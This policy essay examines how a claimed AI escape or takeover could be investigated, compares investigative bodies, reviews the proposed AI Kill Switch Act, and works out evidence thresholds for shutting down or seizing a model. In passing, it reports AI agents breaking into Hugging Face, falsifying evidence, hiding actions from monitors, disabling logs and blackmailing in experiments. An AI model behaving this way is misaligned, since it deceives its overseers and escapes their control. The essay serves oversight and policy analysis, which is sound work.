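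A model that really escaped might have switched off its own logging, so one blank log can't disprove an escape. The case against an escape would be much stronger if the hospitals, the cloud company and the network operators had all kept reliable records and none of them had noticed anything.

Even perfect records would not show why somebody set up the conditions for an incident. Anthropic left Claude's tests connected to the internet by mistake, but a saboteur could have changed the same setting and left the same log entry. To tell a mistake from sabotage, investigators would have to question the engineer who changed the setting and read her messages, and they would need the authority to do both.

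## Who could investigate a claimed AI incident

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in the Guardian in September 2026 that no US government agency has both the legal mandate and the expertise to investigate a claimed AI incident, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They added that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face intrusion had done so with OpenAI's consent. Hugging Face itself was an exception, since it could read its own logs without permission, but everyone who saw the agents' instructions did so with OpenAI's consent.

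Several other people and organisations could each check part of a claim.

| Checker | What it can see | Speed | Whom it depends on | How someone could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim of the attack | Its own logs | Hours or days | Usually nobody involved | Take its servers as evidence, or ask it to stay silent |
| Cloud and network companies | Traffic and rented machines | Hours or days | Developers are big customers | Gag orders, commercial pressure |
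| Security firms | What a client shows them, plus traces from other clients | Days or weeks | The client who pays | Hire a friendly firm, or threaten its government work |
| Independent evaluators | What a developer agrees to show | Weeks | The developer, for access | Refuse access, narrow the questions, redact |
| Government AI institutes | Models and classified material | Days or weeks | The government | Replace the director, or forbid publication |
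| Congressional committees | Whatever a subpoena can reach | Months | The majority party | Vote against a subpoena, or defy it |
| Courts | What the parties must produce | Days for an urgent order, months for the full record | Federal judges have life tenure | Claim state secrets, or settle |
| Whistleblowers | What they saw at work, including motives | Unpredictable | Their employer | Threaten them, or classify what they know |
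| The press | What sources provide | Hours to months | Sources | Secrecy and leak investigations |

### Victims, cloud companies and security firms

Victims are the hardest to keep out of an investigation because they already hold the evidence, as Hugging Face did in July. Federal agents could ask one hospital not to comment on an open investigation, but they would struggle to keep a dozen quiet.

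Cloud and network companies could say whether their traffic data matches the account of the incident. US law sometimes lets courts or the FBI forbid a company from revealing that it has received a demand for records. Such a gag order wouldn't strictly stop the company from publishing its own traffic data, but its lawyers would probably advise it to say nothing.

Security firms know how to read these records. OpenAI hired one of them, CrowdStrike, to validate key findings about the July intrusion, according to OpenAI's August technical report. A firm with a reputation to protect has reason to be honest, but the client chooses what it examines. Governments can also pressure security firms. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke the security clearance of Chris Krebs, who had vouched for the 2020 election as head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The order also suspended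 clearances at SentinelOne, the security firm where Krebs then worked.

### Evaluators and government institutes

Independent evaluators understand AI models better than most judges or reporters, but they have to negotiate for access. In 2026 the terms varied a lot, even between the same evaluator and company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, though it did neither.

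METR had much better access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR could disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. Readers therefore knew that something important was missing, unlike the officials who read the NSA's summaries in 1964.

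Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR is well funded, having raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*, but it still depends on developers for access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) points out that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

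If a government invented an AI escape, an evaluator already working inside the company could contradict the claim, because she might have watched the model running normally that afternoon. Officials who took over the building could send her home, but she would still know what she had seen.

Government institutes, such as the US centre that tested Anthropic's models in June, can test models quickly and may have access to classified evidence. Their weakness is that they work for the government. Britain's AI Security Institute could offer a second opinion that the US government does not control, but someone would have to give it the model and the records.

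### Congress and the courts

Members of Congress can request a company's records by letter, but they may get little in return. On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had referred him to published reports instead. He also noted that those reports describe the agents' task prompt and scoring incentives without releasing them. An investigator would want to read the full prompt to rule out the possibility that the incident was provoked.

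Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He also invited Altman to a hearing on 30 September. Hawley said Altman declined, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

A congressional committee can issue a *subpoena*, a legal order to testify or hand over records, but usually only if the majority party agrees. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute a witness who defies one, so an official acting on the president's wishes is unlikely to be prosecuted. The committee can sue instead, but that can take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021.

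Courts can be faster. Anthropic's lawsuit made the Pentagon's paperwork public within weeks. Outsiders may also be able to sue. Liu reports that in September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face intrusion. If the case goes forward, the group's lawyers could demand internal documents. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit."

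The US government can refuse to give a court evidence that would reveal state secrets. The Supreme Court recognised this privilege in 1953, after the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force said that releasing it would compromise secret equipment, and the Court agreed without reading the report. When the report became public about half a century later, it contained a good deal about poor maintenance but little about the equipment.

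### Whistleblowers and reporters

A colleague who was present may be able to explain why someone set a trap for a model, which logs can't show. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

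Legal protection doesn't make speaking up easy. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said he had resigned from OpenAI partly to speak more freely about the industry.

Government employees face worse risks. An official who gives a reporter classified evidence of a hoax could go to prison, because American secrecy law has no general exception for disclosures in the public interest. The lawful route is usually through an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or a congressional intelligence committee. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

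Reporters can investigate without accepting a company's terms, though they have no right to see anyone's records. Reuters published the story of OpenAI's agents on a German wiki while that subject was still outside the scope of the company's invited investigators. A reporter covering the invented midnight takeover would need officials or engineers willing to talk, and could do little to authenticate a log without expert help.

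### How air-accident investigators stay independent

People who want a better system often point to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create something similar for serious AI incidents. Four features of the NTSB would be particularly useful in a dispute over a takeover.

The NTSB can issue subpoenas, so it does not need an airline's consent to obtain evidence. An AI investigator with the same power could demand prompts from a developer. It could also demand draft orders from a government department if Congress clearly extended the power to cover federal agencies.

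After an accident, aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records, and the NTSB decides who examines them. But investigators can only examine evidence that exists. NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* explains that cockpit voice recorders kept only the last two hours of sound, so they often erased what investigators needed. In February 2026 regulators required 25 hours, but only on newly built aircraft. After two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system, the NTSB found that no federal rule requires cars with partial automation to record crash data. Someone investigating an AI incident could also lack evidence if no law had required the developer to log the model's instructions.

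The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can publish findings that embarrass the government. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the design of the airspace, which is a federal responsibility, posed an intolerable risk.

*The NTSB can't punish anyone or take anything over.* Its recommendations are not legally binding, as PolicyRisk's *National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* notes, and lawyers can't use its reports as evidence in a damages suit. A rule like the second one would help with AI, where companies avoid documenting harm because the documents could help someone sue them, according to the AI Incident Database. Keeping investigation separate from enforcement would matter even more after a claimed escape, because an agency that got custody of a model whenever it found that the model had escaped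 would have a reason to find an escape.

The NTSB also involves manufacturers and airlines in collecting facts, but it alone decides the probable cause. A proposed framework for state governments, described by the news site StateScoop, would similarly bring officials, developers and industry experts into investigations of AI incidents. Developers' knowledge would be useful, but they shouldn't help decide the findings when they are among the suspects.

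Air-accident investigations are slow. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects a preliminary report within 30 days of an inquiry's start and a final one after 12 to 24 months. The NTSB can move faster when it sees a continuing danger, and it made urgent recommendations less than three months after the Washington collision. The government lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic after 18 days, so even a preliminary report on the usual schedule would have come too late. An AI investigator would need to publish basic facts within days.

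The NTSB's independence also has limits. The president nominates its five members, and in May 2025 Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown. Its staff fell from 445 to 416 by September 2025, partly because of a federal hiring freeze, according to the NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission*. If an accident looks like a deliberate crime, the attorney general can also transfer the lead to the FBI. Almost any claimed AI attack on a hospital would look like a possible crime, so an AI board under the same rule could lose the lead to the FBI on the first day.

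### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States already had a board to review cyberattacks, modelled partly on the NTSB. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its members came from government agencies and private companies. It had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into US officials' email.

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security ended the membership of everyone on its advisory committees, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. This included the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies. The order stopped their work, but because it covered all the department's committees, it is poor evidence of an attempt to suppress that inquiry.

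The board was easy to empty because it was created by executive order and the department could dismiss its members at will. Congress created the NTSB by statute, so a president can dismiss a member or restrict the agency's budget but can't abolish it alone. An investigator meant to check the executive branch would need at least that much protection.

### Duties to report an incident

Some laws already require developers to tell a government when something goes wrong:

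- **California.** Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.
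- **New York.** The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, which is setting up an office for this in its Department of Financial Services.
- **European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The longest deadline in the voluntary code of practice is 15 days, and developers have five days to report a model that copies its own weights out of the company. Officials must protect trade secrets in the reports.

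These reports would be most useful against a false claim if several governments held them. A federal official can't easily withdraw a report that California and the EU already have. But confidentiality may keep the public from learning that the report contradicts the official, and the reporting deadlines are too long for the reports to help on the first night.

The definitions also leave gaps. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion, so it would not count as a loss of control under SB 53. OpenAI might have had to report the agents' deception, but only if the deception had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Future Society, a non-profit, wants a national database covering many kinds of incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

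A duty to report incidents also doesn't by itself give anyone the power to investigate them. For general-purpose models, the European Commission both receives reports and can investigate. It can demand documents and access to a model, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. But it can also fine the developer or have the model withdrawn from the market, so developers have more reason to be guarded with the Commission than airlines have with the NTSB.

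### METR's proposals for deeper access

In late July 2026, before its researchers went to OpenAI, METR published proposals for investigating AI misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted companies to track incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

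METR wanted an inquiry to establish what the agents did, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It also wanted investigators to trace the behaviour to its causes, including particular training runs. For this, they would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
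- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct events;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training.

METR suggested *ablation tests* for the most thorough inquiries. These tests remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

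The researchers who then went to OpenAI couldn't run the main model, so they couldn't test it by removing one pressure at a time, the method used in Anthropic's blackmail experiments. Such tests matter because a model can do something alarming for a harmless reason. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, says that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have largely found benign explanations.

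METR designed its list to explain the behaviour of models, so investigators of a staged incident would also need the messages of managers and officials, who may have written the announcement before anything happened. The training-data search could still reveal that someone had taught a model to misbehave, and interviews could reveal who.

Future models may also be harder to investigate. In his September letter to OpenAI, Blumenthal cited safety researchers' warnings that technical changes in GPT-6 Astra could make a similar investigation more difficult. The July inquiry depended heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Without that reasoning, investigators would have to rely more on the agents' actions, their instructions and reruns.

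The law could also require access that now depends on an invitation. A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have the government license private verifiers to monitor the most powerful models. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supports the bill, verifiers would report to the government's AI centre at least twice a year. If one found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Leaving the decision to a judge is sensible, but a government that controlled the licences could still favour compliant verifiers.

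*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) suggested placing government auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and regularly interviewing employees. These auditors would know the systems before a crisis and could check the logs immediately. But if the government was making a false claim, the auditors would also give it a head start in taking over, so somebody outside the executive branch should have the same access.

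### Checking a claim that involves secrets

Developers and officials can reasonably object that some evidence is too dangerous to publish. A report explaining exactly how a model broke into a hospital's computers could help someone repeat the attack, and stolen weights can't be recalled. Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

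But an investigator can examine secret material without publishing it. From 2010, security-cleared British staff examined the source code of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, at a centre Huawei paid for. A board led by the head of Britain's cybersecurity agency published annual reports on their work. Its 2019 report described serious defects in Huawei's software engineering without printing the code. Similarly, cleared reviewers could read a model's logs and report whether it had attacked the hospitals.

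The government issues the clearances, and the Krebs order shows that it can revoke them. Reviewers should therefore have clearances and a legal right of access before a crisis, and a rule should prevent anyone from revoking either during an inquiry without a judge's approval.

Investigators can delay publishing the details of a security flaw so that attackers can't use them before it is fixed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. A report on an AI attack could likewise leave out the working exploit until the victims had repaired their systems. But 90 days would be far too long to withhold the main finding if officials were using an emergency order in the meantime. Reviewers could immediately publish a short statement, such as "the hospitals' logs show no intrusion", along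 with a hash of the full report so that others could detect any changes made before its release.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers in the OpenAI inquiry, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for people to rely on evaluators' opaque judgment. This is a reason to publish as much as possible, and it is strongest for forecasts of what a model might do. METR itself said that much of the redacted evidence in its Anthropic study had several plausible interpretations. Whether a particular machine connected to a hospital at 7:40 p.m. is much less open to interpretation, and a few trusted people could answer that question in private.

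Splitting the investigation among several groups would be safer than leaving it to one. A technical team could establish what the model did, an inspector outside the department that issued the order could read officials' messages, and a court could examine whether the order was lawful. Each would see only the secrets it needed and could publish without the others' permission. Suppose each had a 30% chance of staying silent about evidence of a hoax. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all three stayed silent would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. If one official could dismiss all three, that chance could be close to 30%.

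## How much proof emergency powers over AI should require

Even a fast investigation of a claimed AI escape would take days, but officials may have to decide within an hour whether to stop the model. A law that gives them emergency powers therefore has to specify how sure they must be before they act, and whether taking the model from its developer requires stronger evidence than stopping it.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

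Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The sponsors' text, posted on a House website, covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a large AI system they offer to others. A system counts as large if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Secretary of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year.

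The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a *covered incident* had occurred. Any of four events would count, as long as it happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage.
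- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second event involves any harm. A programming agent that hid a failed test from its monitor might count as the third. METR has documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, so an official looking for an excuse could probably find a real incident that qualifies and would not need to stage one.

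The kill switch bill sets no standard of proof. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither has to agree. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over AI systems "that can cause catastrophic harm." Under the bill's text, the incident need not be catastrophic, but it must already have happened, so a forecast of disaster would not be enough.

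An order under the bill must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It "may include" stopping the model, cutting off its users, suspending particular accounts or shutting the system down. Because that list is open-ended, a government lawyer might argue that an order could also require the company to hand over a copy of the weights. A judge would have reason to doubt this, because the bill requires the company to preserve the weights and doesn't mention transferring them. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that forbids orders to transfer the weights.

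A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. A developer that was sure the claim was false would risk up to $140 million by refusing for a week. The government could also ask a district court to enforce the order, which might get the evidence before a judge sooner than the company's own appeal would.

### Which clauses would help expose a false claim

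After an order, the company must preserve the weights and *telemetry*, the data a system sends out about its own operation. This would stop a developer from deleting embarrassing records. But the bill does not define telemetry or mention the instructions and permissions people gave the model, which investigators would need to detect a provoked incident. It also does not require officials to keep their own drafts and messages.

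The company must also tell the model's users about the order, as far as practicable. That would make a secret shutdown almost impossible, but users still would not see the evidence.

The Secretary must send Congress a report on the determination, the actions ordered and the company involved. The bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the Secretary to attach evidence, so the report could repeat a false claim. Members of Congress would be better protected against false claims if they received the underlying records within two days, with a classified annex if necessary.

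The company's 48-hour petition would be little help against a false claim in the first week, because it does not suspend the order and goes to the same Secretary who issued it.

The company also has 60 days from the order to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit. The court has no deadline for a ruling, though it could presumably suspend the order under its ordinary powers. Two of its judges deferred heavily to the Pentagon in September's ruling against Anthropic. An appeals court normally relies on the record that the agency gives it, so officials could make a false claim hard to challenge by leaving out evidence against it.

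A confidentiality clause exempts any non-public information the company submits from federal, state and local open-records laws. That is reasonable for trade secrets and unrepaired security flaws. The clause would not stop the company from publishing its own logs, but if the company kept them private, reporters could not get them from the government either. The clause does not cover the Secretary's determination, though officials might classify that.

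### Whether the bill would have covered the July intrusion

The sponsors presented the bill as a response to the intrusion into Hugging Face and the June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The disclosure may have hastened the bill's introduction, but it can't have inspired the wording, and neither event fits that wording well.

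OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face "during a security test," in the words of a Reuters story carried by Hiru News. OpenAI could argue that the episode was structured testing, not a covered incident. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment stopped being controlled when the agents left it. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it.

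The government probably has the better argument, since Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. But OpenAI might have a second defence, because the bill identifies covered companies by the technology they offer to others and earn money from, and most of the agents were copies of OpenAI's unreleased research model.

The June dispute fits even less well, because there was no public report that Fable 5 had killed anyone, hidden anything from a monitor or resisted a shutdown.

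Some exclusion for testing is necessary, because otherwise an official could cite any of the hundreds of published transcripts in which researchers tempted a model to misbehave. A better exclusion would apply only while the effects stayed inside the test environment. The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes closer. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), its exception for designed evaluations applies to a model that deceives its developer but not to loss of control.

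Neither version would catch a secretly provoked incident, because the person who set it up would not admit to running a test.

### How the other proposals compare

Congress and California have produced several newer proposals with emergency powers. The table compares three of them with the Kill Switch bill.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What they could order | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
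| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Proportionate action, up to a shutdown | Introduced 23 July; in committee in late August |
| SAFE AI Act | A model poses a "serious and immediate danger" | Secretary of Commerce | Halting a model or blocking its release | Discussion draft released 2 December |
| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Refusing approval or blocking a dangerous model | Announced by early December |
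| California's recommendations | "An emergency" | The state | An immediate shutdown | Published 18 November |

None of these is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

The SAFE AI Act is backed by two Democrats and a Republican. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" along with due process. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and that the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to halt models, while most other measures would take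 18 months to start. If the evaluators are among the later measures, the Secretary could make emergency claims for more than a year before anyone from the evaluation programme could contradict them.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials who wanted to keep a new model off the market would have less need to invent an emergency, but only because they could refuse approval without one.

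The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills both rely on independent organisations to check models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give a verifier that found an imminent risk up to 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary for a possible emergency order. A warning from outside the government would be harder to dismiss as a pretext, although the government would license the verifiers.

California's recommendations come from an executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom issued in September. The order revived an idea from a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) pairs the shutdown power with a requirement that companies develop verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models.

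Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, said he would start work in January on putting "real shutdown authority" into law. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions, quotes him and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had expected the "kill switch" section to be silly but found it useful.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgment. The article relied on summaries and came out before the SAFE AI draft, but the problem it raises is real, because two honest officials could look at the same logs and disagree about whether a danger was immediate. A developer could probably challenge either kind of order in court under ordinary administrative law, but a judge would have little to check if the trigger were vague.

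Anthropic has circulated a draft bill to lawmakers that would restrict the government much more. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that it would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that it might make it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high bar for government action, because two of its models were shut down in June.

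Part of this disagreement is about how severe the alleged event has to be, which is a separate question from how sure officials have to be that it happened. A law could let officials act on a fairly minor incident but require strong evidence of it, or let them act on weak evidence but only if thousands of lives were at stake.

### Calculating a threshold

The amount of proof officials need should depend on what they want to do. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *W* the harm of acting when it is false, and *D* the harm of failing to act when it is true. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*W*, and doing nothing has an expected harm of *pD*. Officials should act if

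*pD* > (1 − *p*)*W*

which is the same as

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The values in this table are invented.

| Action | *W* | *D* | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short shutdown | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Short shutdown of a model that hospitals rely on | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Thirty-day shutdown | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| Transfer of control to the government | 100 | 10 | 91% |

For a transfer of control, *D* includes only the harm that a transfer would prevent and a shutdown would not. If the model has already stopped, that harm may be small. *W* is high because a mistaken transfer could leave officials with a powerful model and no good reason to have it.

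In the earlier example, officials announced that an AI had escaped, and a reasonable listener ended up between 2% and 67% sure that it had, depending on how likely an escape seemed beforehand and how honest the officials were. Anywhere in that range, the announcement alone would justify a short shutdown of an ordinary model but not a transfer of control.

A probability of 67% is odds of 2 to 1, and 91% is odds of 10 to 1. To get from the first to the second, officials would need evidence five times as likely to exist if the claim was true as if it was false. Intrusion records from several hospitals could easily provide that much evidence that an incident was not invented, but they would not help rule out a provoked one.

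If officials ordered 100 shutdowns at exactly 1% confidence, about 99 would be mistakes. The formula still justifies them because the 99 mistakes do 99 units of harm in total, while the one correct shutdown prevents 100. In practice, people would stop taking the alarms seriously long before the hundredth shutdown. Officials could also threaten a developer with repeated shutdowns to extract concessions. Both problems raise *W*, so the threshold for even a short shutdown should probably be well above 1%.

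Someone who thinks a rogue AI could kill everyone might set *D* at a million. That makes the case for a quick shutdown overwhelming, but it doesn't by itself justify a transfer. To justify a transfer, they would have to show that government possession would prevent a large share of the danger that remained after a shutdown. A very capable AI in the wrong hands could also do enormous and lasting damage, which would raise *W*.

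Officials can't measure *p*, so a law would have to describe the required evidence in words. A short shutdown might need only a signed statement of what the model did, when, and how the officials know. For a transfer, Congress could require *clear and convincing evidence*, which means the evidence must show that the claim is highly probable. American courts already demand at least that much before a state commits someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely against their will.

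### When there is no time for proof

A real loss of control might leave no time to gather proof. An AI copying itself to new machines could be much harder to stop after an hour than after five minutes. The best evidence would be on the developer's servers, and the AI might have falsified it, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July. If the law required proof before a shutdown, the AIs best at hiding what they had done would be the least likely to be shut down.

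This is a very good argument for letting officials stop a model on weak evidence, but a much worse one for letting them seize it. A developer can usually halt a model quickly and restart it later, and investigators can examine the preserved weights in the meantime. Once the model is halted, the government loses little by waiting a week to seize it.

Suddenly shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies depend on might still hurt people, even if the alarm is false. The Kill Switch bill would have the Secretary consider this when writing the shutdown rules. It mentions milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving a service to an earlier version. Those steps would lower *W*, but only if the developer had already prepared them.

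#### If the shutdown fails

Suppose the model is still running in its developer's data centre and ignores every command to stop. Officials might then have to enter the building and cut the power. With *W* at 10 and *D* at 100, they should do so if the claim is more than about 9% likely to be true. This threshold is far lower than the one for a transfer, because officials can cut the power and leave without copying the weights.

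If a copy is running somewhere else, taking over the developer would not stop it. Officials would need cloud companies to switch off the machines it was using and network operators to block its traffic. The Kill Switch bill would be of limited use because the Secretary can give orders only to the covered company involved in the incident, which would not include a thief running a stolen copy on rented servers.

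#### If the government needs the developer's help

The developer's engineers would know best how the model behaves, what its traffic looks like and how to recognise a copy. The government might need their help for weeks, and that help matters more than control of the developer. Some of the engineers might resign if officials seized the developer. If the developer refused to help, a judge could order it to carry out specific tasks.

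The argument for waiting is weaker if the developer's leaders are suspects, for example because they may have told the model to attack, since leaving the weights with them would be reckless. A court could have the weights encrypted and divide the key among itself, an independent technical body and the company, so that unlocking them would require any two of the three. That would keep the model from the suspects without giving it to the government. If this lowered *W* to 20 and the danger of leaving the weights in place raised *D* to 60, the threshold would be 25%.

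In the hardest case, officials say they must run the model themselves because nothing else can defend the country against a rogue AI. If that is true, *D* might be as high as *W*, and the threshold for a transfer would fall from 91% to 50%. But someone who wanted the model for other reasons would make the same claim. Officials should therefore have to prove both that the rogue AI exists and that the developer could not run the defence for them. Even in a crisis, a judge could question the company's engineers about the second point within a day.

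### Expiry dates

The Kill Switch bill sets no expiry date for an emergency order, so a shutdown would last until the Secretary lifted it or a court struck it down. Delay favours the government because a petition to the Secretary fails if nobody answers it.

Congress could reverse this with a small change: the order would lapse unless the Secretary answered the petition with reasons and evidence within five days. If the claim were true, the Secretary would have little trouble meeting that deadline, since investigators would have the victims' logs by then. Defending a false claim would mean putting a forged or misleading account in writing while the people who could contradict it were still paying attention.

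Longer shutdowns should require more proof because they do more harm if mistaken. In the table, the threshold rises from 1% for a short shutdown to 23% for a thirty-day shutdown. A law could let the Secretary act alone for the first few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

Officials must be able to ask for more time when an order expires, because the danger may not have passed. A model that had learned to hide its behaviour, for example, might look harmless after five days of testing. But renewals can become a formality, as they have with many American national emergencies that presidents have extended year after year. A judge considering a renewal should therefore ask what officials have learned since the last one. If they have had full access to the records for a month and found nothing new, *p* should have fallen.

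Expiry dates work much better for orders to shut down an AI system than for orders that let officials take possession of one, because officials could keep copies of the weights after the order expires. A temporary order should therefore either forbid officials from copying the weights or require them to encrypt any copy and leave it with a court.

### Separating the declarer from the beneficiary

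The Kill Switch bill partly separates the official who declares an emergency from anyone who would gain by it, because the Department of Homeland Security would not receive the model. But the same official, the Secretary of Homeland Security, would determine that an incident had occurred, order the shutdown, rule on the company's petition, check compliance and impose the fines.

The SAFE AI Act would give the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary, whose department also tests AI models. Formal independence within the department may do little to protect evaluators from White House pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at a supposedly independent Commerce Department centre for AI safety had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Evaluators in that position might find it hard to dispute an emergency that the White House had announced.

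A law could bar any agency that helped declare an emergency from using the affected model for a set period, such as a year. It could also stop military and intelligence agencies from gaining access through an emergency order, so that they would have to negotiate a contract as they do now. Intelligence agencies may have the best evidence of a foreign attack, and they could still present it, but they would have less to gain from exaggerating it.

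Such a rule would restrain agencies more than it would restrain a president, who can direct one department to declare an emergency and another to benefit from it. Only someone outside the executive branch can keep those two roles separate when the president directs both departments. That is a good reason to require a court's approval for any transfer of control, and a vote in Congress if the government wants to keep the model.
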